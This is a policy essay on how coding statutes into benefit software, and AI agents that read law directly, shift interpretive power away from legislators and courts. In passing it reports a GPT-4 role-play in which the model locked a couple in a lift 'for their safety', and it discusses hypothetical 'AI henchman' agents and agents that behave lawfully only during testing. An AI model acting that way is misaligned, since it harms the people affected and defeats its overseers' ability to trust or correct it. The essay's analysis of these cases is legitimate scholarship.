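The fund had also simplified the list of family situations that people could choose from, which might confuse them. A separated mother who can't find her situation on the list has to pick the nearest one, and the file then records that choice as her own statement. In a borderline case between two of the benefit schemes, the fund's treatment favoured the claimant, possibly without anyone noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the full article, classifies the developers' unnoticed choices as imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

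This is good evidence that unnoticed choices exist in a large working system, but it doesn't show how much they matter. The researchers never read the payment code, so they could not count how many of the 5.5 million people received a different amount because of a choice.

According to the interviews, public works engineers rather than lawyers write the housing benefit regulations in the ministry, and the specialised offices involved treat them much like technical standards. If the fund says it cannot program a draft regulation, the ministry rewrites the draft. The supervising ministries can't see the fund's code and lack the expertise to inspect it. They set targets for improving the code, but the fund chooses those targets. The fund's technical staff therefore influence the law while it is being drafted as well as afterwards. This seems less worrying than a choice hidden in code, since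 the ministry publishes the final regulation, but readers cannot tell which clauses reflect policy and which reflect the limits of an old computer system.

Filling gaps can also be harmless, or even necessary. The researchers found that one ministerial order printed €459 instead of €59.47, and that another omitted a whole table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022, after the errors were reported. The fund could hardly have stopped paying people in the meantime, so its staff presumably used figures that were not in the published law.

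### A formula from outside the government

Governments often buy their encodings from contractors. Arkansas runs a Medicaid programme that pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to approve. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Academics designed the formula, and a private company wrote the software. No statute specified how many weekly hours of care a person needs if she cannot get out of bed alone, so whoever set the hours for her group was making policy.

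Many people lost hours of care, and some of them sued. In October 2016 Brant Fries, who had helped create the formula, testified in the federal case *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. The litigation revealed that the company's software mishandled some conditions, including cerebral palsy. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Citron and the law professor Ryan Calo, opens with this testimony. It reports that programmers put wrong rules into American benefit systems more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose.

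Contracting can split the encoder's role between several parties, as it did in Arkansas. The state chose to use a formula, the academics chose which conditions counted, and the company made the remaining choices when it wrote the code. A nurse who thought the result was absurd could no longer change it. An article reposted by The Living Library blames distorted policy on contractors' programmers who had no legal training. That may be part of the explanation, but the French engineers had no legal training either, and they worked for the state. Adding law students also did not fix the bankruptcy tools in Escher and colleagues' experiment. A problem more specific to contractors is that the agency may not know which questions the contractor had to answer on its own.

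Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace similar discrepancies and behind-the-scenes decisions in the development of a Polish algorithm that sorted unemployed people into profiles. Officials and developers again had room to choose how to sort people, because a statute can require categories without saying who belongs in each.

### How a small choice gains force

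Code applies the same reading of a statute to every claimant, so even a tiny choice adds up. If the French fund's code used a reading of a doubtful point that cost each recipient €1 a month, recipients would lose €66 million a year in total. A recipient would be unlikely to go to court over €12 a year, and the error might not show up in the accounts because it would be under half a percent of the budget.

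The choice is also hard to see, even for a judge. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, points out that American officials increasingly have to evaluate claims through digital systems, which shape the record that courts later rely on. If the system has no field for a fact, the official may never write it down. The file will then look complete to a reviewing judge, who will have no reason to ask about the missing fact.

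Citron argues that programmers make rules without public comment. An agency that makes a rule for thousands of people doesn't have to give each of them a hearing, and she regards public comment on the draft as the traditional substitute for individual due process. When a programmer makes the rule, people lose the chance to comment and can only ask for hearings, where officers tend to trust the computer. In her view, the programmer has "vast and effectively unreviewable discretion" because neither public comment nor hearings provide an effective check.

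She adds that the usual legal test for how much procedure a person is due works badly for software. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs what the person stands to lose, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, against what the safeguard would cost the government. Suppose a coding choice costs each of 20,000 claimants $30 a month, and an expert would charge $40,000 to work out what the program does. A single claimant stands to lose $360 a year, so no hearing officer would order the examination for her, even though the claimants together lose $7.2 million a year, 180 times the expert's fee. The test goes wrong because it weighs the whole cost of understanding the program against one person's share of the benefit.

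Even a claimant who gets a hearing starts at a disadvantage. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022) compares her to a defendant who may use only the prosecutor's interpretation of the law. In an ordinary dispute, each side argues for the reading that favors it, and a judge decides. The program contains only its designer's reading, and it has already produced a result by the time she objects.

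The designer usually has to choose how to fill a gap in the statute before a court has ruled on it. When a legislature changes a tax, the tax office's program has to be ready by collection time, but the first judgment on the new provision may come years later. Civil servants or private lawyers therefore decide hypothetical cases "behind the curtains", as Merigoux puts it. They may do this conscientiously, but taxpayers don't see their reasons.

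### From the caseworker's desk to the design team

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large public agencies in the Netherlands. These agencies used to rely on street-level officials, who dealt with clients in person and had ample discretion over individual cases. As computers took over routine decisions, these officials disappeared from some fields, and system analysts and software designers became the key actors. Traffic fines are one of the paper's examples. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can let the driver go if a passenger is in labour. When a camera photographs the car and a computer sends the fine, someone must have decided in advance whether that excuse counts and how a driver could raise it.

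Discretion therefore moves from caseworkers, who can question the person they are deciding about, to designers, who decide about a category of people before any of them has applied. This puts designers in a position closer to a legislator's, which supports Citron's view that programmers are making rules.

The French evidence, however, suggests that "the designer" is rarely one person, since IT staff, ministry engineers and managers each controlled part of the result. Citron's word "programmer" describes whoever chose a question on a form fairly well, but it fits the Arkansas formula badly because the state decided to remove the nurses' discretion.

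### What caseworkers do with gaps

The reply that human officials interpret too is strongest where the statute is silent. Under the old Arkansas system, two people with the same disability could receive different hours of care because different nurses had visited them. The nurses had not published their rules of thumb or invited comments on them, and may not have known they had any. Citron's complaint that the public had no say in the rule applies to the nurses too, although they used many unwritten rules instead of a single coded one.

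People can at least examine a coded rule. Lawyers in Arkansas could question a designer of the formula under oath and establish that the software mishandled cerebral palsy. They could not have examined the habits of a whole nursing staff this way. If claimants win, the corrected rule also applies to people who never complained. The French researchers rebuilt the rules of a national benefit with less than two months of one person's work. A study of how clerks across France apply the same rules would take far longer and would be out of date once the clerks changed jobs.

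Writing code can also expose a gap, as it did in the government trials. In Merigoux's recommended method, the programmer proposes a rough translation of a provision and the lawyer looks for a situation it handles wrongly. If the programmer has assumed that each child belongs to one household, the lawyer asks about separated parents who share custody, and they look for another provision that covers them. A clerk who had never dealt with shared custody might not think about it until such a case arose, and would then have to improvise.

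The reply is convincing as a comparison between kinds of discretion, but it doesn't reduce the designer's power, since one lawsuit can correct every case only because a single choice decided them all. Someone also has to find that choice before a court can correct it, and in France even the supervising ministries could not. Publishing the code would help, though the fund's COBOL was public and nobody outside the fund could read it.

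Caseworkers still have one advantage over software because they can respond to a person whose circumstances nobody foresaw. A designer can try to preserve this advantage by letting the user choose between several readings of a provision. Merigoux thinks this is costly and often impossible, because nobody can list all the readings in advance.

Researchers could measure how much power a gap in a statute gives the designer. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* takes the enacted text of Italy's electoral law and applies every reading that an algorithm could legitimately follow to the complete data of a national election. An agency could do the same with its benefit files. If all the defensible readings of a provision produced payments within a few euros of one another, the choice between them would hardly matter, but if the payments differed by hundreds of euros, a minister or a legislature ought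 to choose.

### What courts have made of code

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), one of the clearest decisions on the status of code, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the agency from using its formula. The court accepted that the claimants would probably show that the agency had not given the public proper notice of the switch to the formula. Because the formula determined how much care people received, the agency could not treat it as an internal tool.

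The decision came early in the case and concerned only one state's procedures. The court also didn't find that the formula gave people too few hours. An agency that loses for failing to consult the public can publish the same formula, take comments and adopt it again. Claimants can also argue that the cuts violate due process or conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act, two arguments that the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) lists alongside the failure to consult.

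Under US federal law, an agency can issue an "interpretive" rule, which only explains what a statute already means, without asking for public comment. If encoding a statute is interpreting it, as this report argues, an agency could defend its code as exempt from that requirement. The defence is weakest where the statute is silent, because there are no words for the code to explain. No reading of the Medicaid statute yields a number of weekly hours for each group of patients. American courts have also looked at whether officials treat a supposedly interpretive document as binding, which counts strongly against a program that will not approve any other number.

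Courts have been less helpful about individual outputs. When the Australian Taxation Office disowned its computer-generated letter to Mr Pintarich, the Federal Court agreed that the letter recorded no decision, because no official had reached one. An output with no legal effect can still harm the person who receives it, because she will act on it and may have nothing to appeal. COHUBICOL treats legal effect as one of the main ways law protects people. For example, a benefit letter that counts as a decision binds the claimant until somebody overturns it, but it also gives her the right to ask for that.

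In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that the administration cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control of the officials responsible for it. A handwritten program passes this test even if it contains many unnoticed choices, because officials could in principle explain it. Systems that learn their own rules may fail it. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one American state agency claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. If that is accurate, the gaps in those rules have been filled, and no official can say by whom.

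The Arkansas and Australian rulings came after the systems were in use. Merigoux proposes letting a tax authority send a batch of hypothetical problem cases to a special court while its programmers are still writing the code. The court's answers would guide the code but carry less weight than a judgment in a real dispute. This would not be possible everywhere, since Australia's federal courts, for example, decide only actual disputes. Someone would also have to argue for the hypothetical claimant, or the court would hear only from the agency.

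## AI agents that read legal text directly

Designers fill gaps in a statute early because a program needs an answer before the first claimant applies. An AI agent that reads the statute itself can interpret those gaps when a case arises. It can look up the text in force that day, consider one person's facts and ask for more, much as a caseworker would. When the Australian Parliament changed "must" to "may" in 2022, the benefit system kept cancelling payments for more than two years because nobody rewrote the code. An agent that consulted the Act before each cancellation would at least have read the new wording.

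### Loyal agents and henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues consider AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer, though none existed when they wrote. They contrast a law-following agent, which serves its principal (the person who gives it instructions) only within the law, with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and the agent expects to get away with it. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, because getting caught would hurt its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues think some people would want to buy one.

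"Law-Following AI" gives priority to core criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and doesn't require agents to obey every law perfectly. It leaves open whether an agent may sometimes do something that might turn out to be illegal. It proposes that the law place duties on agents directly, without making them legal persons.

O'Keefe and colleagues' case for law-following agents is strongest for agents that do government work. In the United States, suing or prosecuting officials afterward is a weak check, because officials often have immunity, their employers often pay the damages and a president can pardon crimes. Governments therefore depend on preventing illegal acts through oaths, court orders and procedures that need several officials to agree. A human official may also refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent built only to carry out its principal's wishes has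 neither motive. In high-stakes settings, they would require anyone deploying an agent to show first that it follows the law.

Robodebt fits this argument well, since averaging a year's income plainly broke the Social Security Act. An agent designed to refuse illegal orders could have declined to send the debt letters. But its department would presumably have told it that averaging was lawful, so it would have needed a rule for when to believe the department.

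### Law in place of developers' values

AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it does what its principal intends, and value-aligned if it also stays within ethical limits, which its developer usually sets. In early 2024 Google tuned its Gemini image generator to draw a wider range of people. It then drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused requests for pictures of a white couple. Many critics took this as evidence that AI companies build their employees' politics into their products.

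O'Keefe and colleagues share some of that worry. Developers are a small and unrepresentative group, while the law in a republic has a better claim to represent everyone. Lawyers also broadly agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disputes about what a legal rule means, but no such courts exist for ethics. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law still needs interpreting, and quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that human decision-makers must therefore remain part of the process.

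The argument from legitimacy seems right for a statute's clear core. It is weaker in the penumbra, because a court settles a dispute months or years after the agent has acted. Until then, the agent relies on its own reading, which comes from how its developer trained it.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may defeat a rule's purpose by looking for the nearest course of action that the words don't forbid. Following the spirit requires moral and social judgment to work out that purpose, so Hernandez Delgado concludes that this approach "collapses back into value alignment".

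A reader can ask what Parliament wanted without asking what would be best, and some statutes state their purposes. But where a statute has several purposes, or legislators disagreed about them, the reader has to weigh them, and an AI agent would do so by whatever sense of their importance it acquired in training.

Hernandez Delgado also doubts that law is an easier target than values. An agent might behave lawfully during testing and differently once deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves write that agents will not follow the law by default, since nobody can yet reliably make an advanced system follow any instruction. This is a serious objection to relying on such agents, but it applies equally to agents trained on a developer's values.

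### Textualist or purposivist

In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) record the participants' criticisms in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* but do not claim that the group agreed on them.

One criticism is that an agent that never breaks a rule enforces it perfectly against its own user, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. A rule that regulators seldom invoke could also start to bind everyone. The proceedings give the example of European data protection law, under which comprehensive automated monitoring could give force to rules that their drafters never expected to be applied so aggressively.

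Another criticism is that somebody has to decide how the agent interprets statutes. A textualist gives most weight to a statute's words, and a purposivist to its aims. Two US Supreme Court cases show why the choice matters. In *Locke*, the question was whether "prior to December 31" included the 31st. In *Kirby*, prosecutors charged an officer with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier.

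| Case | Strict textualist agent | Purposivist agent | The Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing on December 31 | Too late | Probably in time | Too late |
| Arresting the mail carrier | Illegal | Legal | Legal |

Neither agent matches the Court in both cases. A developer could avoid choosing a theory by having the agent predict what a court would do, an option the workshop discussed at length. But prediction needs decided cases, and judges' published opinions often leave out part of their reasoning. Prediction would also work worst for provisions that rarely reach a judge, including many whose coding affects benefit claimants.

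Participants also discussed the many rules that require people to act "reasonably". Researchers have compared language models with human jurors on whether it was negligent to omit a precaution. Jurors cared more about whether other people usually take the precaution than about its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should count for more. The models' judgments followed the same pattern as the jurors'. Other comparisons found differences that depended on the model used. Some at the workshop also argued that matching jurors is a questionable goal, since people may reasonably expect more of a machine than of a person.

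### How far models agree on a rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The model learned that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and when a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The word "harm" can be read to support either decision.

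To measure such variation, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models and reworded each as a rule, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

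For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

The first figure sounds worse than it is, because a single dissenter among five is enough to break the consensus. Suppose each model independently departs from the usual answer some fixed share of the time:

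| How often each model departs | Conversations without consensus |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 13% | 50% |
| 32% | 85% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 94% |

If each model gave the usual answer 87 times in 100, the models would disagree in half of the conversations. But the disagreement rate for the two worst rules was above 85 percent, which is close to what coin tosses would produce, so the models hardly shared a reading of those rules.

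Part of the trouble may be that the rules didn't apply to the cases being judged. If somebody asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, it's hard to say whether the answer shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. One model may treat the answer's silence on this as compliance and another as a breach. He et al. point out that training methods based on such principles never check whether a principle applies to the case. A drafter of statutes would normally begin by specifying when a rule applies.

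He and colleagues also tested how the models read rules by default. They asked each model to judge the same response three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule broadly, as a purposivist might, and with an instruction to read it narrowly, as a textualist might. Where the broad and narrow readings gave opposite answers, the researchers checked which answer matched the model's unguided one. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, to different degrees, but the lean varied by rule. The broad reading dominated entirely for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most models read a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultures narrowly.

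A model that has not been told how to interpret legal text still has a default approach, which it learned in training, perhaps without its developer intending it. Another company's model has a somewhat different default.

Telling the models how to interpret the rules reduced disagreement. He and colleagues tested twelve instructions modelled on lawyers' guides to interpretation on the five rules that caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. With no instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest level for all five rules. Some rules responded to many of the instructions and others to only a few, so no single instruction works for every rule.

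He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules. The method simulates twelve readers, one for each instruction, finds the conversations on which they disagree most, and searches for wording that reduces the disagreement. It can include a penalty for undesirable wordings, such as long ones or ones that depart too far from the original. Without the penalty, the method could reduce disagreement by changing what a rule does, for example by rewriting a benefit statute to say "pay nobody". He and colleagues report that the rewriting made judgments significantly more consistent, and they compare it to an agency issuing regulations under a vague statute. The comparison is fair, except that an agency has authority to choose among the possible meanings and the program does not.

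These results come from models now well behind the best, and from principles much vaguer than most statutes. Newer models might agree more often on a benefit rule, but agreement would not show that they had read it correctly.

Some lawyers hope that models could report what ordinary people mean by a word, since they learn from so much ordinary writing. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, warns that a model given a rule applies its own opaque sense of the words, which may differ from what its developers meant. Caputo also calls language models "majoritarian machines" because they tend to follow the views that predominate in their training data. This hardly matters for core cases of "vehicle", but it matters for a word like "single" in a benefit rule if people in different communities use it differently and only some of them write much online.

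### The choice moves into training and instructions

Developers increasingly write down how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its a model specification. These are rule texts with open texture of their own, and the way a model learns from them involves interpretation at several points. In Anthropic's original method, as He and colleagues describe it, the process runs as follows:

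1. A model answers a request that might be harmful.
2. A copy of the model criticises the answer in light of one principle, chosen at random.
3. The first model revises its answer, and the pair repeat this several times with new principles.
4. The developer trains a new model on the revised answers.
5. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer uses those choices for further training.

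In steps 2 and 5 a model decides what a principle means, much as a judge would, but without hearing arguments or publishing reasons. Training then builds thousands of these decisions into the system. Somebody can find the line of code where a legal encoder chose a reading of "living with", but nobody can point to the place in a trained model that holds its reading of "harm".

Behaviour documents also lack some of the aids that lawyers use to interpret unclear statutes, such as legislative debates and committee reports. He et al. find no comparable record for the constitutions they studied, even when the public helped to write one. In a project with Anthropic, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The organisers then rewrote the popular statements in the form that training required, so the final wording was still the developers'.

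Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the interpretive method as one of several things a designer must decide. The others include which country's law applies, which areas of law count and how certain the agent must be that it is complying. They complain that companies often make the key decisions about such documents out of public view. A company that trained its agents to obey the law would still be deciding what that involves in each of these respects.

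An agency that buys such an agent can add its own instructions. In the invented weekly benefit, a claimant whose wages arrive before she finishes the job gets $100 for the fortnight if wages count on payday, and nothing if they count as she works. Suppose 10,000 claimants are in her position and the agent counts wages on payday in 70 percent of cases. Then 7,000 people receive $100 and 3,000 with identical facts receive nothing, whereas a program would at least have treated them all alike.

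This variation has one advantage, since two claimants who compared letters would notice the problem. But no agency could defend it for long. The obvious fix is to instruct the agent that wages count on the day they are paid. Although this instruction is in English, it does the same thing as a line of code. Somebody has chosen a reading of "earned" and applied it to everyone, probably without public comment.

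An agency that wanted reliable results would end up writing many such sentences, which together would form an encoding. A lawyer could read it more easily than a COBOL program, but it would be less predictable because the agent has to interpret the instructions too.

Caputo suggests relying more on examples, as courts do. On Hart's account, each decision about a doubtful word becomes a precedent, and over time the precedents mark out where the word applies. People who help write an AI system's principles could likewise judge concrete cases to guide the system. An agency could do this by having officials decide the first doubtful claims and letting the agent follow their decisions. Caputo warns that a model asked to generate test cases may produce mostly typical ones, when the system needs unusual ones.

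### Proportionality in the law of war

Some legal standards resist formal statement so strongly that a machine could apply them, if at all, only by reading and judging. Under the principle of proportionality in the law of war, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm expected from it would be excessive compared with the military advantage expected. An encoder might try this:

```
refuse the attack if
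    expected civilian harm > k x expected military advantage
```

She would have to express both quantities in numbers and then choose *k*. Suppose that destroying a bridge would probably kill two civilians and delay an armoured column by six hours. The principle provides no way to convert hours of delay into lives. A fixed rate would not work either, because six hours may be decisive if a town is being evacuated and worth almost nothing if the column is already retreating. The workshop proceedings quote the view that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. States have likewise often regarded direct participation in hostilities, which makes a civilian a lawful target, as largely undefinable.

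An agent that reads the principle directly avoids the formula but still has to decide whether to approve the attack on the bridge. If it approves when it expects two deaths and refuses when it expects ten, it is applying a rate that nobody chose openly. Making the agent a textualist or a purposivist would not help much, since both would agree that the question is whether the harm is excessive.

Investigators could estimate the hidden rate by giving the agent hundreds of hypothetical attacks, changing one detail at a time and recording when it starts to refuse. A military lawyer could then judge whether those thresholds are defensible. An agent that is too permissive kills civilians unlawfully, and one that is too cautious may refuse a lawful target and leave allied soldiers exposed.

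The law of war mostly regulates how armies use weapons, not how the weapons are designed. The International Court of Justice treated even the legality of nuclear weapons as depending mainly on the circumstances of their use. Exceptions include the bans on biological and poisoned weapons, and states must also review a new weapon's legality before deploying it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that design rules would fit best where a state cannot supervise an autonomous system closely enough to ensure that it uses force lawfully. Such a rule could require tests like the one above, but someone would still have to decide what the passing thresholds should be.

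### Attaching the law to each action

If training determines how an agent reads legal text, one response is to check its actions from outside. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an architecture for this. Each agent would have an entry in an independent public registry that ties it to a responsible person or organisation, and would operate under contracts written partly in ordinary language and partly in code. A separate component, the "legal interlock", would check each significant action before it took effect, and would allow it, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or forward it to the system that holds the agent's records.

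Each contract could contain a legal context clause that lists where the agent works and what kinds of activity it carries out, and identifies the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply. When the agent tries to act, the system selects the relevant provisions, normally in the version then in force, and records which version it used. Australia's federal register of legislation can already supply the text of an Act as it stood on a given date, but most official registers do not notify computers when a law changes.

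How the system applies a provision depends on whether anyone has turned it into code:

| Provision | What decides when the agent acts |
|---|---|
| In code, such as a spending limit | A rule engine, which always gives the same answer to the same facts |
| Not in code, such as a duty of good faith | An evaluator named in the contract: a person, a model or a mixture of the two |
| Unresolved by either | A responsible person |

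Blycha and colleagues accept that nobody can reduce reasonableness to code, so they pair an open standard with a precise rule that need not mean the same thing. For example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and must also contact its owner five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy. Code can check whether the agent made contact. A person or a court decides later whether it acted as a good agent, unless the parties have also asked the evaluator to judge each purchase in advance. If the two parts conflict in a later dispute, the ordinary language prevails by default.

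This interlock would solve some of the problems with ordinary encodings. The record would show which version of the law the system had applied. The agent also could not alter the check, so the check would still work if the agent had only pretended to follow the law during its tests. Blycha and colleagues regard law-following agents as complementary, since they would give the interlock fewer actions to block.

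There is little evidence yet on how well the whole design would work. Blycha and colleagues report that simulations are under way but give no results. They cite a trial by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino of a simpler outer layer for government advice, which made models cite approved sources and referred some questions to people. Across about 12,600 scored answers, the layer improved all four models tested.

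The evaluator does the hard part of interpretation, and the parties to the contract choose the evaluator. Two companies whose agents trade with each other can bargain over that choice, but people who deal with a government agent are in a weaker position. If the Australian employment department had run its cancellations this way in 2022, the system would have identified from the word "may" that the section now called for a judgment about each person, and sent the question to the evaluator. If the department had named a model as the evaluator, the discretion that Parliament created for officials would have gone to the model. Only the organisation responsible for an agent signs its mandate, so the job seeker would have had no say in who interpreted the law in her case.

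## Whose interpretation a government AI system should follow

A company can name its agent's evaluator in a contract, but a government agency already has several candidates, because judges, the President, the Justice Department and the agency's own lawyers all claim some authority over what its statutes mean. A human official with a doubtful case refers the question to a superior and waits. For an agent that decides thousands of claims an hour, somebody has to choose in advance whose interpretation it will follow.

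Whose interpretation the system follows usually makes little difference, because the possible interpreters agree. In 2026 they disagreed about the Presidential Records Act, a 1978 statute that makes US presidents' official papers public property. On 1 April the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives controlling legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Act was unconstitutional. On 20 May a federal judge ordered most White House staff to comply with it.

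### Predicting what a court would hold

Courts have the strongest claim because they hear both sides, publish their reasons, don't work for the agency, and issue orders that officials must obey. But federal judges won't answer hypothetical questions, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict how a court would rule. The idea goes back at least to Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1897 that by law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Holmes recommended looking at the law from the viewpoint of a bad man who cares only about what will happen to him.

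An agent that took Holmes literally would be dangerous. Suppose an agency wants to stop paying a group of claimants, and its agent estimates:

```
Chance that a claimant sues                            5%
Chance that the court then reaches the legal question 40%
Chance that it then rules against the agency          90%
Chance that a court stops the agency
    0.05 x 0.40 x 0.90                               1.8%
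```

The bad man goes ahead because he puts his risk at 1.8 percent, but the figure that bears on legality is 90 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues rule out one version of this mistake by accepting that an agent must not count on bribery or pardons. For the same reason, it should ignore the chance that nobody sues. It has to predict what an honest court would hold if it decided the point.

O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that many questions never reach a court. This is a large gap. According to Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, most of what the executive branch does is not subject to judicial review (*Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, Executive Functions). Where there are no judgments, a "prediction" is mostly the model's own opinion. A defender can reply that the method at least allows some testing. An agency could store the agent's predictions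 and score them whenever a court rules. A good record would be some reason to trust the agent on questions that courts never decide, though litigated disputes are seldom typical.

An agent must also know which court's interpretation to predict. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration refused to apply some appeals court rulings to anyone except the claimant who had won. Its later rules require it to publish such a ruling and apply the court's interpretation to claimants in that region. An agent could do the same, but that would mean treating two otherwise identical claimants differently because they live in different states.

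### The President and the Attorney General

Section 7 of Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February 2025, makes legal opinions from the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees" in their official work (*Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, Federal Register, 2025). Employees may not present a contrary interpretation as the government's position without permission from the President or written permission from the Attorney General.

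The case for having a government AI system follow the President's interpretation of the law is stronger than critics sometimes allow. The Constitution tells the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and he can't execute a law without deciding what it means. Voters can remove him, but they can't remove an agency lawyer or a software company. With a single interpreter, different agencies also treat people alike. Goldsmith writes that the President's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch has a long pedigree and considerable support in recent Supreme Court decisions.

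Goldsmith objects to how the administration uses that authority. Earlier presidents almost always left legal questions to lawyers outside the White House, and accepted that those lawyers would block some of their plans. Goldsmith argues that this administration has set out to remove that resistance by hiring loyal lawyers and dismissing others. In his view, a president who makes whatever he wants lawful by saying so, without consulting the law, is running a lawless presidency, except where the courts or Congress check him.

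AI agents would make it easier for a president to control the executive branch. In Goldsmith and Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower would sit at the President's desk giving orders and nothing would happen. Presidents can't supervise millions of employees. Rozenshtein imagines an "oracle", trained on the President's speeches, posts and feedback, that officials would have to consult before acting. He guesses that perhaps 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as benefit claims, and those decisions are the hardest for a president to control now. Goldsmith doubts that a system could reliably learn a president's preferences when they are unstable. Rozenshtein replies that it only has to do better than the present bureaucracy.

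Even a perfect prediction of what the President wants would have no authority under section 7 of the order, which covers only his opinions "on questions of law". An agent that followed the order could therefore insist on a written opinion about a legal question, signed by the President or the Attorney General, and ignore speeches and posts. That would keep a stray remark from cutting off anyone's benefits, but it would not help much against a president whose lawyers will write whatever opinion he asks for.

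### Whether software is an "employee"

Section 7 of the order binds employees, as defined in section 2105 of title 5 of the United States Code. Roughly, an employee is an officer or individual whom an authorised official has appointed to the civil service, who performs a federal function, and who works under supervision. An AI benefits agent performs a federal function and may well work under supervision, but nobody appoints it to the civil service, and it would be odd to call it an individual.

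Read literally, the order does not cover software, because software is not an employee. Fuller would have asked what the order is for. Its stated policy is presidential control of the whole executive branch, and it would be strange for that control to bind a clerk but not the program that replaced her. The literal and purposive readings give opposite answers here, as they did for the sleeping passenger.

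The order may not need to cover software directly, because it covers the officials who use it. An official who signs a letter drafted by an agent is advancing the interpretation in that letter. An official who configures an agent to use a reading the Attorney General has rejected is probably doing so too. The order is harder to apply when an agent adopts a reading nobody gave it and writes to 10,000 claimants with no one checking, because nobody chose to advance that reading. The contractor who built the agent is usually not an employee under the definition.

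A President could fix this by adding one sentence to the order. However, a claimant could not rely on that sentence, because under section 8 the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If an agent ignored an Attorney General's opinion that favoured a claimant, she would have to argue from the statute.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

Presidents rarely decide legal questions themselves, leaving them instead to the Attorney General, who by custom passes them to the Office of Legal Counsel. Executive officials treat the office's opinions as binding "as a matter of custom", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

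These opinions are attractive to an agent because they are long, reasoned and written in ordinary legal English, and many are public. The office has career lawyers and decades of precedent that sometimes constrain a president. Goldsmith notes that its earlier opinions contradicted two initiatives of the second Trump administration, on birthright citizenship and on refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated. The office's statement of best practices commits it to giving advice based on its best understanding of the law, rather than defending the administration's plans as an advocate would.

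The Records Act opinion tests how far that commitment can be trusted. *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026), written at the request of the President's own counsel, argues that Congress has no power that supports the Act and that the Act intrudes on the President's independence. Its best evidence is that for nearly two centuries presidents took their papers home, and Congress negotiated for them or bought them. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) alleges in its complaint that the White House decided the Act was unconstitutional before asking for an opinion to that effect.

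In *A New Low?* (2026), Jonathan Shaub, who once worked in the office, criticizes its 52 pages of reasoning for never mentioning the Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules about property of the United States. The Justice Department had relied principally on that clause in 1977, when it defended an earlier records law before the Supreme Court. In 1978 the office itself told Congress that it was "clear" that Congress could legislate to preserve a president's historically valuable papers. Shaub accepts that lawyers can argue about whether the clause covers official documents, but he faults the office for not addressing the question.

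One bad opinion arguably shouldn't discredit the rest, so an agent could follow the office by default and stop when an opinion shows warning signs. Some signs are easy to check. For example, an agent could compare an opinion with the government's earlier briefs and flag a constitutional clause that the opinion omits. But an agent that can overrule the office whenever it finds the reasoning poor is following its own reading, even if it consults the office first.

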